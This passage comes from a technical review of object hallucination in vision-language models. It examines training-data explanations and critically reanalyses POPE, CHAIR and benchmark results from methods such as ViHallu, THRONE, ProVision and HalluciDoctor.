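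But a written list removes all doubt about what is in the picture, so in terms of the earlier odds, it is strong enough evidence to outweigh any expectation. A language model could therefore pass this test perfectly and still rely too much on context when the visual evidence is weak.

On its own, CLIP chose a present object over an absent one 83% to 87% of the time. LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter version scored 91% on POPE's random questions, higher than CLIP's 83%, so CLIP's score isn't a limit on what a language model can learn from its features. The connector appeared to lose little information, because probes that classified images did almost as well on its output as on its input. When Jing and colleagues tried improving the encoder and the connector, POPE accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less.

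There is also evidence of context bias in the encoder. Hosseini and colleagues found that image encoders relied on accompanying objects before any language model was involved. In LLaVA, the instruction data can't have caused this part of the problem.

### Objects that were rare in pretraining

An object that is rare in instruction data was probably also rare in the much larger collection of captioned images that trained the encoder. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how often each ImageNet category appears in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. They had one language model list synonyms for each category, searched the captions for those synonyms, and used a second language model to remove irrelevant matches, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers.

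CLIP-style models trained on LAION were much more accurate on categories that were common in its captions. The original CLIP, which was trained on private data, showed a similar pattern. It recognized 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs overall but less than 10% in more than ten categories, including the night snake. LLaVA and GPT-4V also failed to recognize a night snake. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) also links performance, across 27 test collections, to how often concepts appear in both the images and captions of the pretraining data.

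Even in CLIP, some of the difficulty comes from the wording of category names. Parashar and colleagues improved recognition by replacing these names with more common synonyms. For example, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is about ten times as common in the captions. The photographs and their encoded features stayed the same, so CLIP must have encoded useful information that it didn't match to the rarer name.

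Song and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 does worse on objects that are rare in its instruction data, but pretraining is an important alternative explanation. If the same objects are rare in both datasets, the correlation can't show which one caused the errors. An experiment by Zhang, Unell and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. Training the connector raised LLaVA's accuracy from 48% at best to 86% without changing the encoder, so the encoder had evidently already learned enough about most ImageNet categories, and the model lacked later training. Pretraining can therefore explain fewer of the errors, at least when the object is the subject of its photograph.

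Like rarity in the instruction data, rarity in pretraining mainly explains misses, not hallucinated forks and chairs.

### Training that makes little use of the image

A broader possibility is that training teaches models to rely too little on pictures in general. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The paper questions whether POPE tests vision, but the drop may be small because a random quarter of the tokens still samples every part of the picture, which could be enough to recognize most of COCO's larger objects.

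Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, measured how much each generated word depends on the image. They compared the probability of each token given the real picture with its probability given a copy that was almost entirely noise:

$$d = \frac{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{\max(p_{\text{clean}},\, p_{\text{noisy}})}$$

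A value of at least 0.25 means that the token depends on the picture, and a value below −0.25 means that the token is more likely without the picture. Tokens in between are called image-invariant. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, most tokens were image-invariant, including those for most of the hallucinated objects and most of the correctly named ones, so low dependence on the picture isn't a clear sign of an error.

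Shen and colleagues also report that about 95% of hallucinations were within three tokens of an image-invariant token. But most tokens are image-invariant, so almost any word would be close to one. The figure can't support a claim about the cause until it is compared with the same percentage for correctly named objects.

They then changed how much weight each kind of token had during training. Giving more weight to tokens that depend on the picture should reduce hallucination if neglect of the image causes it, but the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell in three of the five settings and rose in the other two. Giving more weight to tokens that were more likely without the picture reduced hallucination more consistently. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on LLaVA's original instruction data, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 48.8%, while the share of real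 objects mentioned fell only from 78.7% to 77.6%.

That is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on neglect. Shen and colleagues suggest that most of the tokens they emphasized don't name objects, so emphasizing them reduces the weight of noisy object names. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Their experiments with removing data challenge the coverage account more directly. Removing the 10% of training examples whose answers depended most on the picture reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 57.0% to 44.4%. Removing a random 10% reduced it to 52.8%, and a random 20% to 50.4%, with almost no change in how many real objects the model mentioned. Deleting examples at random can't improve object coverage and probably reduces it slightly. If these results hold up in repeated runs, some of the hallucination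 in LLaVA's descriptions comes from how much it trains on its data, regardless of which objects the data cover.

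## What happens when questions on non-primary objects are added?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changed only which objects the training questions are about. Several groups have trained models on data that cover more of each image, but they changed other things at the same time. Their models usually did better on general tests. Changes in POPE scores were small and mixed. The clearest drop in hallucination was in free descriptions, and it came from training that also named absent objects.

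### Ways to bring in overlooked objects

The method closest to this idea is *MMEvol* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which rewrites existing instruction data. Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue that most instruction data focus on primary objects and neglect "less frequent non-primary objects", and that training on such data can lead to hallucination. They started with 163,000 examples, each with its own image, and had a vision-language model rewrite them over three rounds. Each round uses one of three kinds of rewriting, chosen at random. The first kind produces a question about something else in the picture. In their example, a question about the number of people becomes one about the number and colors of the flags in the distance.

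The phrase "less frequent non-primary objects" doesn't distinguish an object's prominence in the image from its rarity in the dataset, and neither does the published prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to write a new question and answer that are "even more rare" than the original, but no definition of "non-primary". The flags are certainly in the background, but flags may or may not be rare in the dataset.

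The other two kinds of rewriting add reasoning steps or change the format, for example by turning a question into a request for a poem. If all three kinds are equally likely, only about a third of the rewrites target overlooked objects, although the prompt for adding reasoning steps also asks for one or two new object categories. Luo and colleagues discarded rewrites that a model judged to be no improvement and ended up with 447,000 examples. The new data therefore differ from the old in size, difficulty and format as well as coverage.

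In *See Different, Think Better*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) look for what a particular model leaves out when it describes an image. Their method, ViHallu, starts with the model's description. Such descriptions tend to focus on the primary objects in complex scenes, so an object detector lists everything it can find. A language model uses the description and the list to write seven questions. InternVL2.5-38B, a stronger vision-language model, answers them from the image, and three other models check the answers. Dai and colleagues discarded the roughly 20% of answers that fewer than two of the three accepted.

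The descriptions also lead to negative questions, where the right answer is no. For example, if a model describes trees in a field that has none, the question writer tends to ask whether there are trees. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) similarly fills in templates with objects that a model has identified correctly and objects it has hallucinated, and adds questions about attributes, positions and relations. Both methods correct a model's own errors, so neither tests coverage alone.

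ViHallu also uses altered images. Of its 6,770 images, 5,051 are copies in which an image generator changed an object or the background, for example by replacing the grass around grazing zebras with a sandy desert. Some questions are asked about both the original and the altered image and have different answers for each, which makes guessing from context less useful. A model trained on ViHallu's roughly 50,000 examples could improve because of these pairs even if the questions covered no additional objects.

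Wang and colleagues tried to improve coverage more directly. They built LVIS-Instruct4V by having GPT-4V write a conversation and a description for each of 110,000 COCO photographs, with the LVIS labels as a guide. Words for position, number, size, color, material and shape are more frequent in it than in LLaVA's data. However, those frequencies measure detail, not how many of the objects in each photograph the questions cover.

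Programs can also generate the questions. *ProVision* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) starts from a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Its 24 programs for single images fill in templates to generate questions such as whether the plants or the olives are closer to the camera, or what shape the hat in a certain region is. Any object in the graph can be the subject of a question, so for LLaVA's garage photograph a program could generate a question about the bicycle as easily as one about the SUV. The method still misses objects that nobody labelled or that a detector failed to find.

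The published examples for these 24 programs include no question about whether an absent object is present, so the data could be useful for separating the effect of coverage from that of negative questions. But Zhang, Xue and colleagues tested their models on general benchmarks, not on POPE or CHAIR.

### Effects on yes-or-no questions

Dai and colleagues further trained three finished models on ViHallu's data. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 78.5% to 82.1% for MiniGPT-4 v2 and from 86.5% to 87.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It stayed at 89.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, the newest of the three.

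These averages combine misses and hallucinations, but the reported scores are enough to separate the two. POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. If $A$ is the accuracy and $F$ the F1, both written as fractions, then

$$\text{present objects confirmed} = R = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad \text{absent objects reported} = R + 1 - 2A$$

The table applies this to POPE's adversarial version.

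| Model | Present objects denied, before | After | Absent objects reported, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 v2 | 6.7% | 11.9% | 47.2% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.5% | 15.1% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.7% | 15.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

MiniGPT-4 v2 hallucinated less but missed more objects, so part of the change comes from answering "no" more often. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL missed slightly fewer objects and hallucinated slightly more. Dai and colleagues credit the better adversarial scores of MiniGPT-4 v2 and LLaVA-1.5 to weaker associations between objects that often appear together. That explanation doesn't fit LLaVA-1.5, because its whole gain came from fewer misses. However, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported only 4.7% of random absent objects, down from 7.8%, while Qwen2-VL's rate rose from 1.9% to 2.3%.

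The popular version is less useful here. The questions about present objects don't change between versions, so a model should miss about the same share in each. LLaVA-1.5's original scores imply that it missed 19.1% in the popular version and about 16.5% in the other two, so at least one of those scores is probably wrong or comes from a different test run.

Most of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance. On 1,500 negative questions, Qwen2-VL's rise from 8.7% to 10.7% would be about 30 extra wrong answers. If the two rates came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 percentage points, so a two-point rise could not be clearly distinguished from no change. Comparing the answers question by question would be more precise, but that requires the individual answers.

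Results also vary between training runs. Dai and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on four separate subsets of their data, each with about 4,200 examples. All four models improved on the original, but their F1 scores differed by up to 0.7 points. Training Qwen2-VL on the full data raised its average F1 by only 0.2 points.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 110,000 conversations from LVIS-Instruct4V in place of LLaVA's generated examples and left the rest of the instruction data unchanged. F1 on POPE fell from 85.9 to 84.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 85.9 to 85.3 for the 13-billion-parameter one. When trained on both sets, both models scored 86.0.

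This result counts somewhat against the idea that broader, more detailed data will reduce hallucination on its own. But the new data also had fewer examples than LLaVA's set of about 158,000, a different writer and, in the published samples, longer answers. The drop in F1 might reflect more missed objects, more hallucinations or both, and POPE wouldn't show any improvement on LVIS categories outside COCO's 80.

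*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also suggests that training on particular objects isn't enough to reduce hallucination. It describes further training on RefCOCO and related datasets, whose phrases each pick out a particular object in a COCO photograph. Ordinary next-word training on this data lowered the model's accuracy on POPE's popular version. When an added objective also supervised the model's representations of individual image patches, accuracy rose instead.

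### Listing objects before answering

The training experiment in *THRONE* covers each image much more fully. The researchers added a list before each original LLaVA training answer, giving the objects in the image and their positions on a three-by-three grid. Each list starts with the largest object and includes up to three objects per category. For the garage photograph, the list would contain 11 of the 12 labelled objects, including the bicycle.

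Each list also names six absent categories and marks them as absent. The method favors categories that often appear with the objects in the image, and it strengthens this preference by raising the probabilities to the tenth power. If a truck is twice as likely as a boat to appear with those objects, it becomes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely to be picked first. The absent objects are therefore nearly always plausible, much like those in POPE's adversarial questions.

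At test time, the trained model first lists the objects it detects and then answers the question or describes the image. To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers also trained versions without the absent objects. They took the labels either from COCO alone or from Visual Genome where available (about 40% of the images).

The next table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.3, which predates LLaVA-1.5. Precision and recall for descriptions are averaged over categories. The POPE columns are derived from the reported precision and recall on that test.

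| Objects in the training lists | Description precision | Description recall | POPE: present objects denied | POPE: absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists | 79.9% | 65.3% | 2% | 71% |
| Present, COCO labels | 82.4% | 69.2% | 5% | 52% |
| Present, COCO and Visual Genome labels | 85.8% | 60.4% | 5% | 49% |
| Present and absent, COCO labels | 83.2% | 68.8% | 12% | 32% |
| Present and absent, COCO and Visual Genome labels | 86.2% | 67.0% | 18% | 17% |

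Lists of present objects alone lowered the share of absent objects wrongly reported as present on POPE from 71% to about 50%, with only a small increase in misses. With COCO labels, descriptions also became more accurate and more complete. This is the best evidence among these results that naming more of the present objects can reduce hallucination without negative examples.

The result in *THRONE* isn't conclusive, because the model also listed objects at test time. Writing a list first may help a model even if training on lists taught it nothing new about recognizing objects. Separating these effects would require a model that was trained on lists of present objects but answered without writing a list, and *THRONE* doesn't include one. The original model was also a poor baseline, since it answered yes to 71% of the questions about absent objects.

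The second and third rows are closer to a controlled comparison. They use the same images, number of examples and format, and differ mainly in which objects the lists contain. Using the more varied Visual Genome labels raised the precision of descriptions by 3.4 points but lowered recall by 8.8. On POPE, the share of absent objects reported as present barely changed.

The lower recall may come partly from differences in vocabulary. For example, COCO labels computer monitors as TVs, but the language model that reads the descriptions for *THRONE* doesn't count a monitor as a TV. A model that learns to say "monitor" from Visual Genome could therefore be marked as missing the TV. The comparison also can't show whether the wider labels helped with objects outside COCO's 80 categories, because the test doesn't cover them.

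For LLaVA-1.5, *THRONE* reports results only with absent objects included. Precision in the model's descriptions rose from 69.9% to 86.1% and recall from 56.4% to 77.0%, so it both hallucinated less and left out less. But labels from COCO alone did just as well, with a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 76.6%. On these categories at least, the additional objects in Visual Genome seem to have added nothing.

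Training accounted for much of the gain. When the trained LLaVA-1.5 described images without first making a list, precision was 79.3% and recall was 76.1%, so more than half of the improvement in precision and nearly all of the improvement in recall remained. Naming absent objects doesn't directly train a model to mention present ones, so the fuller coverage probably caused most of the improvement in recall. The improvement in precision could have come from either part of the lists, the present objects or the absent ones.

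POPE's F1 changed much less, from 86.1 to 86.7, and fell to 84.8 when the trained model didn't make a list. With listing, the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported as present fell from about 20% to 10%, but the share of present objects it wrongly denied rose from 9% to 16%, so F1 rose only slightly. The model's descriptions did not show this tradeoff.

### Gains on general tests

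Broader data often raise general scores even when hallucination hardly changes. Training on ViHallu's data raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 images, from 69.6 to 84.0, but its POPE accuracy stayed the same. The training answers came from a much larger model, which may have taught Qwen2-VL-7B to write fuller answers. Wang and colleagues likewise raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, another general test, from 30.5 to 34.6, while its POPE score fell.

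Dai and colleagues also used MMHal-Bench, which tests for several kinds of hallucination, including wrong attributes and counts, and uses a language model to judge the answers. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 70% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 51% to 48% for Qwen2-VL. The test has only 96 questions, so the drops are about four answers and three answers, respectively.

MMEvol's main result is an average gain of 3.1 percentage points across 13 tests, compared with a model trained on the original 163,000 examples. The model has the same design as LLaVA-NeXT and uses Llama 3 8B as its language model. Luo and colleagues list two hallucination tests among the 13, POPE and HallusionBench. The average would rise by the same amount if neither of those scores changed and the other 11 rose by about 3.7 points each, so it doesn't show whether hallucination changed.

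The ProVision experiments control better for the amount of data. Zhang, Xue and colleagues replaced a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data with questions generated from Visual Genome, so the total number of examples stayed constant. They tried each proportion with short answers, multiple-choice questions and an even mix of the two. The average score over eight general tests rose in all 12 settings, from 56.6 to between 56.9 and 58.7.

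The answer format mattered almost as much as the new questions. When the generated data replaced half of the original data, the average was 56.9 with short answers and 58.6 with the mix. This difference of 1.7 points compares with a gain of 2.1 points in the best of the 12 settings. Researchers who study coverage without keeping the format constant could easily mistake one effect for the other.

The pattern across tests also suggests that training on certain skills helped the model. With half the data replaced and formats mixed, the largest gains were on the two parts of CV-Bench, where scores rose from 58 to 65 and from 61 to 69. CV-Bench tests skills such as counting and judging depth, which many of the generated questions require. Scores on MMBench and MME, two broader tests, fell by 1.7 and 0.9 points.

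Zhang, Xue and colleagues found that hand-labelled images aren't essential. Replacing half of the data with questions based on automatically generated scene graphs raised the average to 58.7. They also added Visual Genome questions to both stages of training for xGen-MM-4B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, and its average over 11 tests rose from 58.5 to 60.1. Questions that cover more objects can therefore be produced with little manual work, but these experiments don't show whether they reduce hallucination.

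### A comparison that would isolate coverage

The table sets the hallucination results beside the general ones. MM-Vet stands for several general tests in the LVIS-Instruct4V row.

| Experiment | Model | Hallucination result | General result | Only coverage varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvol, Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT design, Llama 3 8B | POPE and HallusionBench count toward the general average | Average of 13 tests up 3.1 points | No: also reasoning, format and amount of data |
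| ViHallu, Dai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE accuracy 86.5 → 87.8 | LLaVA-Bench 59.3 → 67.7 | No: also altered images, negative questions and a stronger answer writer |
| ViHallu, Dai and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | POPE accuracy 89.1 → 89.1 | LLaVA-Bench 69.6 → 84.0 | No: same changes |
| LVIS-Instruct4V, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE F1 85.9 → 84.0 | MM-Vet 30.5 → 34.6 | No: also the answer writer, answer length and amount of data |
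| ProVision, Zhang, Xue and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Not tested | Average of 8 tests 56.6 → 58.7 at best | No: also question types, format and some images |
| Object lists, *THRONE* | LLaVA-1.5 | Description precision 69.9 → 86.1; POPE F1 86.1 → 86.7 | Not tested | No: also absent objects and listing at test time |

A cleaner experiment would use two sets of questions about the same images, with the same number of questions per image. All the questions in one set would be about primary objects, while half of those in the other would be about non-primary objects. The sets would have matching templates, answer lengths and answer formats, and either the same negative questions or none.

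The objects would also need to match by category. For the garage photograph, the first set could include a question about the color of the SUV that people are packing, and the second could include one about the color of a car parked behind it. Both are cars, so the number of questions about cars stays the same. Replacing the SUV question with one about the bicycle would change how often the data mention cars and bicycles, so any effect might come from the balance of categories, which researchers can test separately by rebalancing the data.

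Programs like ProVision's could write these questions. They start from labels that give each object's position, so they could select background objects by size and location. Some differences between the two sets of questions would be hard to remove. It takes more words to identify one parked car among several than to refer to the SUV being packed, and labels of small objects are more likely to be wrong. Including the location in both sets would help with the difference in length, and people could check a sample of the answers for errors.

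Two models would then train from the same starting point, one on each set, with several runs each. Both would answer questions about absent objects and about present objects of different sizes, and would also describe images freely. If covering non-primary objects reduces hallucination, the second model should report fewer absent objects without denying more of the present ones. If the second model only misses fewer background objects, the gap in coverage explains misses, and something else must explain most of the hallucinations. The small changes in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on POPE's adversarial questions fit this second outcome better, but they are weak evidence because ViHallu's data differs in so many ways.

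The test would have to be larger than POPE. A comparison of two independent samples needs roughly 13,500 negative questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 9% in the share of absent objects reported as present. That is nine times as many negative questions as one version of POPE contains. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one would reduce the number needed.

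Repeating the experiment with a recent model would also be useful. The newest model in the table, Qwen2-VL from 2024, gained the least on POPE, possibly because it had less room to improve or because its original training already covered background objects better. A model like Qwen3-VL could have even less to gain on COCO's 80 categories, so a fair test would include objects outside that list.

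## What happens when the data are rebalanced toward rare objects?

Rebalancing LLaVA-1.5's instruction data toward rare objects raised its scores on general tests but barely changed its POPE score. Hallucination fell much more in an experiment on two other models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl. Most of that drop came from deleting false statements from the training data, and a smaller part from showing objects in unusual combinations.

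### Removing examples with only common content

Song and colleagues rebalanced LLaVA-1.5's data in two stages. They first cut the 665,000 examples to about 581,000 by removing many that had only common content. They then replaced the removed examples with synthetic versions of examples that had rare content.

In the first stage, every noun, object, object pair and question type gets a sampling probability:

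$$P_e = \frac{\tau}{N_e}$$

$N_e$ is the number of examples that contain the entity $e$, and $\tau$ is the threshold between head and tail, which is 304 for objects. A man appears in about 56,000 examples, so $P_e$ is 304/56,000, or about 0.5%. If a hair dryer appeared in 100 examples, its $P_e$ would be 304/100, or about 3. An object always passes if its $P_e$ is 1 or more.

An example passes the object check if any of its objects passes. A picture of a man with a hair dryer therefore always passes, while a picture of a man and a chair passes about 3% of the time. The program runs the same check on nouns, object pairs and question types, then keeps the example if it passes more than a set number of checks. Song and colleagues don't give that number, but one pass was probably enough, because checking only objects kept 198,000 examples and checking all four kinds of entity kept 582,000.

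The first stage rebalances the data only mildly, because a picture of a man and a chair can be kept for one unusual noun in the answer. Even if all 100 hair dryer examples are kept, their share of the data rises only from 0.0150% to 0.0172%, an increase of about 14%.

### Synthetic examples for the tail

The second stage can change the balance more. Song and colleagues set the number of synthetic versions of each tail example by the highest $P_e$ of anything in it. If that value is from 1 up to 5, the number is its square root, rounded down. If it is higher, the number is two. A hair dryer has a $P_e$ of about 3, so an example with one gets one new version if it contains nothing rarer. An object that appears in only 10 examples has a $P_e$ of about 30, so each of those examples gets two. The object's count can therefore triple to 30, which is still tiny compared with the count for men.

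To make a new version, an image generator called ControlNet redraws the picture in a different style, a process meant to preserve its main objects. A captioning model describes the result, and LLaMA 3 expands the caption into a conversation. As with LLaVA's original data, the model that writes the questions works only from text.

The new questions aren't always about the rare object. In one published example, the rare object is a church beside a railway, but the question is how many villages are visible, and the answer mentions the church only in passing. In another, the rare objects are a coffee table and a planter, but the question is about decorative elements, and the printed part of the answer mentions only potted plants. These examples add rare objects to the training images but don't necessarily give the model practice in answering questions about them.

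### One baseline accounts for much of the average gain

The full method raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on all eleven main benchmarks, with an average relative gain of 4.36%. The largest increase was on SEED-Bench-2, a broad multiple-choice test, from 48.7 to 57.4. But in a second table, which compares methods of selecting data, Song and colleagues give the original model's SEED-Bench-2 score as 57.2, which would make the improvement 0.2 points instead of 8.7.

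The next table recalculates the average for each baseline, and for the ten other tests alone.

| SEED-Bench-2 baseline | Average relative gain after removing examples | After adding synthetic examples too |
|---|---|---|
| 48.7 | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 57.2 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Test left out | 0.4% | 3.0% |

It isn't clear whether the correct baseline is 57.2 or 48.7. The 57.2 may be a copying error, since the baseline row in that table matches the rebalanced model's row in four of its five columns. Models trained on data chosen by other methods scored about 47, which fits 48.7 better.

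LLaVA-1.5's 8.5-point gain on SEED-Bench-2 is hard to believe, given that only 13% of the examples were removed. Its score on the older SEED-Bench rose only from 60.6 to 61.0 after the same change. Song and colleagues also rebalanced the data for ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained with more detailed captions, and its SEED-Bench-2 score stayed at 59.6. They may have tested some of the models with different settings, which could explain the discrepancy. The safest figure for LLaVA-1.5 is probably the 3.0% average gain excluding SEED-Bench-2. For ShareGPT4V, the average gain over all eleven tests was 1.9%.

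Without SEED-Bench-2, removing examples barely changed the average, and nearly all the improvement came after the synthetic examples were added. OK-VQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge, had the largest remaining gain, from 53.2 to 57.4, but its scores varied widely between similar training datasets. Leaving question types out of the selection lowered the OK-VQA score from 55.3 to 50.0, while leaving objects out raised it to 56.7. Adding 50,000 synthetic examples to the original data, without removing anything, gave 57.3, but adding 100,000 gave only 54.5.

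### POPE scores hardly moved

POPE isn't one of the eleven benchmarks in the average. In the table that compares selection methods, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.2 on POPE with the original data, 87.2 after the first stage and 87.4 after both stages.

A difference of 0.2 points is well within sampling error. POPE has 3,000 questions in each of its three versions, as *ESC* (2026) describes, so an accuracy near 87% on one version has a standard error of

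$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{3000}} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. The 0.2 points would be six answers. Averaging over all 9,000 questions would reduce the error, but not as much as 9,000 independent questions would, because the three versions share their images and their questions about present objects.

Song and colleagues don't say whether the score is accuracy or F1, or which version of POPE they used. Neither accuracy nor F1 alone can separate misses from hallucinations.

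An appendix gives slightly different scores, including for the full method, which drops from 87.4 to 86.9.

| Training data | Examples | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 665,000 | 86.9 |
| Selected by object frequency only | 198,000 | 86.3 |
| Selected by all four kinds of entity | 582,000 | 87.2 |
| The same, plus synthetic images and conversations | 665,000 | 86.9 |
| The same, plus repeated tail examples | 665,000 | 86.6 |
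| The same, plus new captions for existing tail images | 665,000 | 87.7 |

Going by these figures, the full method didn't change the POPE score. Writing new captions for existing images gave the best result, but its lead of 0.8 points over the original data is about one standard error for a difference between two independent scores. The appendix also has copying problems, since two models trained on different amounts of data have identical scores on all eleven tests listed there.

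Other ways of choosing 581,000 examples, none of which deliberately favors rare objects, did about as well. Selecting by the size of the model's errors gave a POPE score of 87.2, selecting by how well image and text match gave 87.0, and selecting by how predictable the text is gave 86.8.

POPE is also a weak test of this method. The rarest objects that Song and colleagues report in POPE questions rank around 1,100th by frequency, which is still within the head. Rebalancing could therefore have increased or reduced hallucination of tail objects without affecting these scores.

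### Common questions gained more than rare ones

If rebalancing works by filling gaps in the tail, it should help most with rare content. Song and colleagues tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They ranked the questions by how common their nouns, objects, object pairs and question types are, apparently in ScienceQA rather than in LLaVA-1.5's training data.

| ScienceQA questions | Original data | Full method | Gain |
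|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest 5% | 67.9 | 70.1 | 2.2 |
| Rarest 10% | 70.0 | 70.5 | 0.5 |
| Rarest 15% | 67.9 | 68.3 | 0.4 |
| Rarest 20% | 68.5 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Most common 80% | 74.6 | 78.6 | 4.0 |
| All | 69.3 | 70.2 | 0.9 |

Accuracy rose 4.0 points on the most common 80%, almost twice as much as on the rarest 5%. This isn't what we would expect if the new data mainly helped with rare objects. The rarest 10% includes the rarest 5%, so if the groups are the sizes their names suggest, accuracy on the next-rarest 5% must have fallen from about 72.1 to 70.9.

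The table also has an arithmetic problem. If the last two groups together made up the whole test, the original model's overall accuracy would be

$$0.2 \times 68.5 + 0.8 \times 74.6 = 73.4$$

but the reported figure is 69.3. For the full method, the same calculation gives 76.7 instead of 70.2. The groups therefore can't be a simple 20/80 split of the questions behind the overall score, which makes the 4.0-point gain hard to interpret.

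Chance could also account for the gain in the rarest group. ScienceQA has 21,208 questions in total, so the rarest 5% includes at most about 1,060. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores near 69% would be about 2 points with that many questions, and larger with fewer. In any case, ScienceQA doesn't measure object hallucination.

### Cleaning the data first

In *HalluciDoctor* (2024), Yu, Li and colleagues first cleaned LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples by removing statements that didn't match the images. They then added pictures showing objects alongside others they rarely appear with. They trained models after each step, so the effect of cleaning can be separated from the effect of the new pictures.

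To clean a training answer, a program first breaks it into objects, attributes and relations, such as a clock in the background of a dinner. ChatGPT turns each one into a question, and three vision-language models answer it from the image. If their average agreement with the training answer is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT deletes the corresponding phrase.

By Yu and colleagues' measure, 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's data mentioned an absent object before cleaning and 8.3% did afterward. Li, Zhou and colleagues found almost no hallucinated objects in a sample of LLaVA-1.5's training captions, but they used CHAIR, which checks only COCO's 80 categories, and GPT-4 had a list of those labels when it wrote LLaVA's descriptions. Yu and colleagues counted a wider range of objects and used GroundingDINO to add missing labels. Their figure probably includes errors that CHAIR doesn't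 check for, along with real objects that GroundingDINO missed. False training statements are therefore a more plausible cause of hallucination outside COCO's categories than the CHAIR result suggests.

Cleaning could also make object coverage worse. If the three models miss a small bicycle, ChatGPT will delete a correct mention of it. The cleaned descriptions were about 9% shorter. Making the check stricter by raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 left hallucination in MiniGPT-4's descriptions almost unchanged, but the model's MME score fell from 1,207 to 739. According to the supplement to *HalluciDoctor*, a cutoff that is too high removes almost all the content.

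### Adding objects to unusual scenes

The second step addresses misleading co-occurrence. Suppose that the training text often hallucinates clocks, and that clocks appear most often with tables. The method looks for scenes with objects that often accompany tables but seldom accompany clocks. Each candidate object $i$ gets a score:

$$S_i = \frac{n^*}{n_i} \times \frac{m_i}{n^*} = \frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

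Here $n^*$ is how often clocks appear with tables, $n_i$ is how often clocks appear with object $i$, and $m_i$ is how often tables appear with object $i$. The first fraction favors unusual combinations, and the second keeps them plausible. The simplified form holds when $1 \le n_i \le n^*$ and $m_i \le n^*$.

For example, suppose cats appear with tables 200 times and with clocks 4 times, so they score 50. Chairs appear with tables 400 times and with clocks 200 times, and surfboards appear with tables twice and with clocks once, so both score 2. The method therefore adds a clock to a picture with a cat, and a sentence saying that the image also contains a clock. In a published example, it adds a bird to a picture of a supermarket.

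This rebalances the combinations in which objects appear, rather than shifting the data toward rare objects. Models mostly hallucinate common objects, so the new pictures may well add more examples of common categories. But a model trained on pictures of clocks in more kinds of scenes should be less likely to infer a clock from a table.

The supplement to *HalluciDoctor* gives POPE scores for MiniGPT-4 after training on each dataset. It also includes LRV-Instruction, another team's dataset with negative questions.

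| Training data | Random: accuracy | F1 | Popular: accuracy | F1 | Adversarial: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 75.1 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| LRV-Instruction | 64.4 | 72.6 | 63.4 | 72.3 | 60.7 | 70.6 |
| Cleaned LLaVA | 79.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 68.5 | 72.0 |
| Cleaned LLaVA with added objects | 80.1 | 80.4 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 74.2 |

In the adversarial version, cleaning raised accuracy by 5.3 points and the added objects raised it by another 3.4. Based on accuracy and F1, the share of absent objects that MiniGPT-4 wrongly reported fell from 62% to 44% after cleaning, but the share of present objects it denied rose from 12% to 19%. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model saying "no" more often.

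Adding the objects lowered the share of absent objects that the model wrongly reported from 44% to 37%, while misses stayed at 19%. With 1,500 negative questions, a drop of 7 points is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The results are less clear in the other versions, where misses rose from 16% to 18% (random) and from 21% to 25% (popular). The miss rate should be the same in every version, so the scores probably come from different runs or different samples of questions.

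In free descriptions, cleaning the data accounted for about four fifths of the reduction in hallucination for both models tested, and the added objects accounted for the rest. Yu and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl describe 500 images and measured the share of sentences that named an absent object. For MiniGPT-4, the share fell from 35.0% to 19.6% after cleaning and to 16.6% with the added objects. For mPLUG-Owl, it fell from 32.6% to 22.2% and then to 19.3%.

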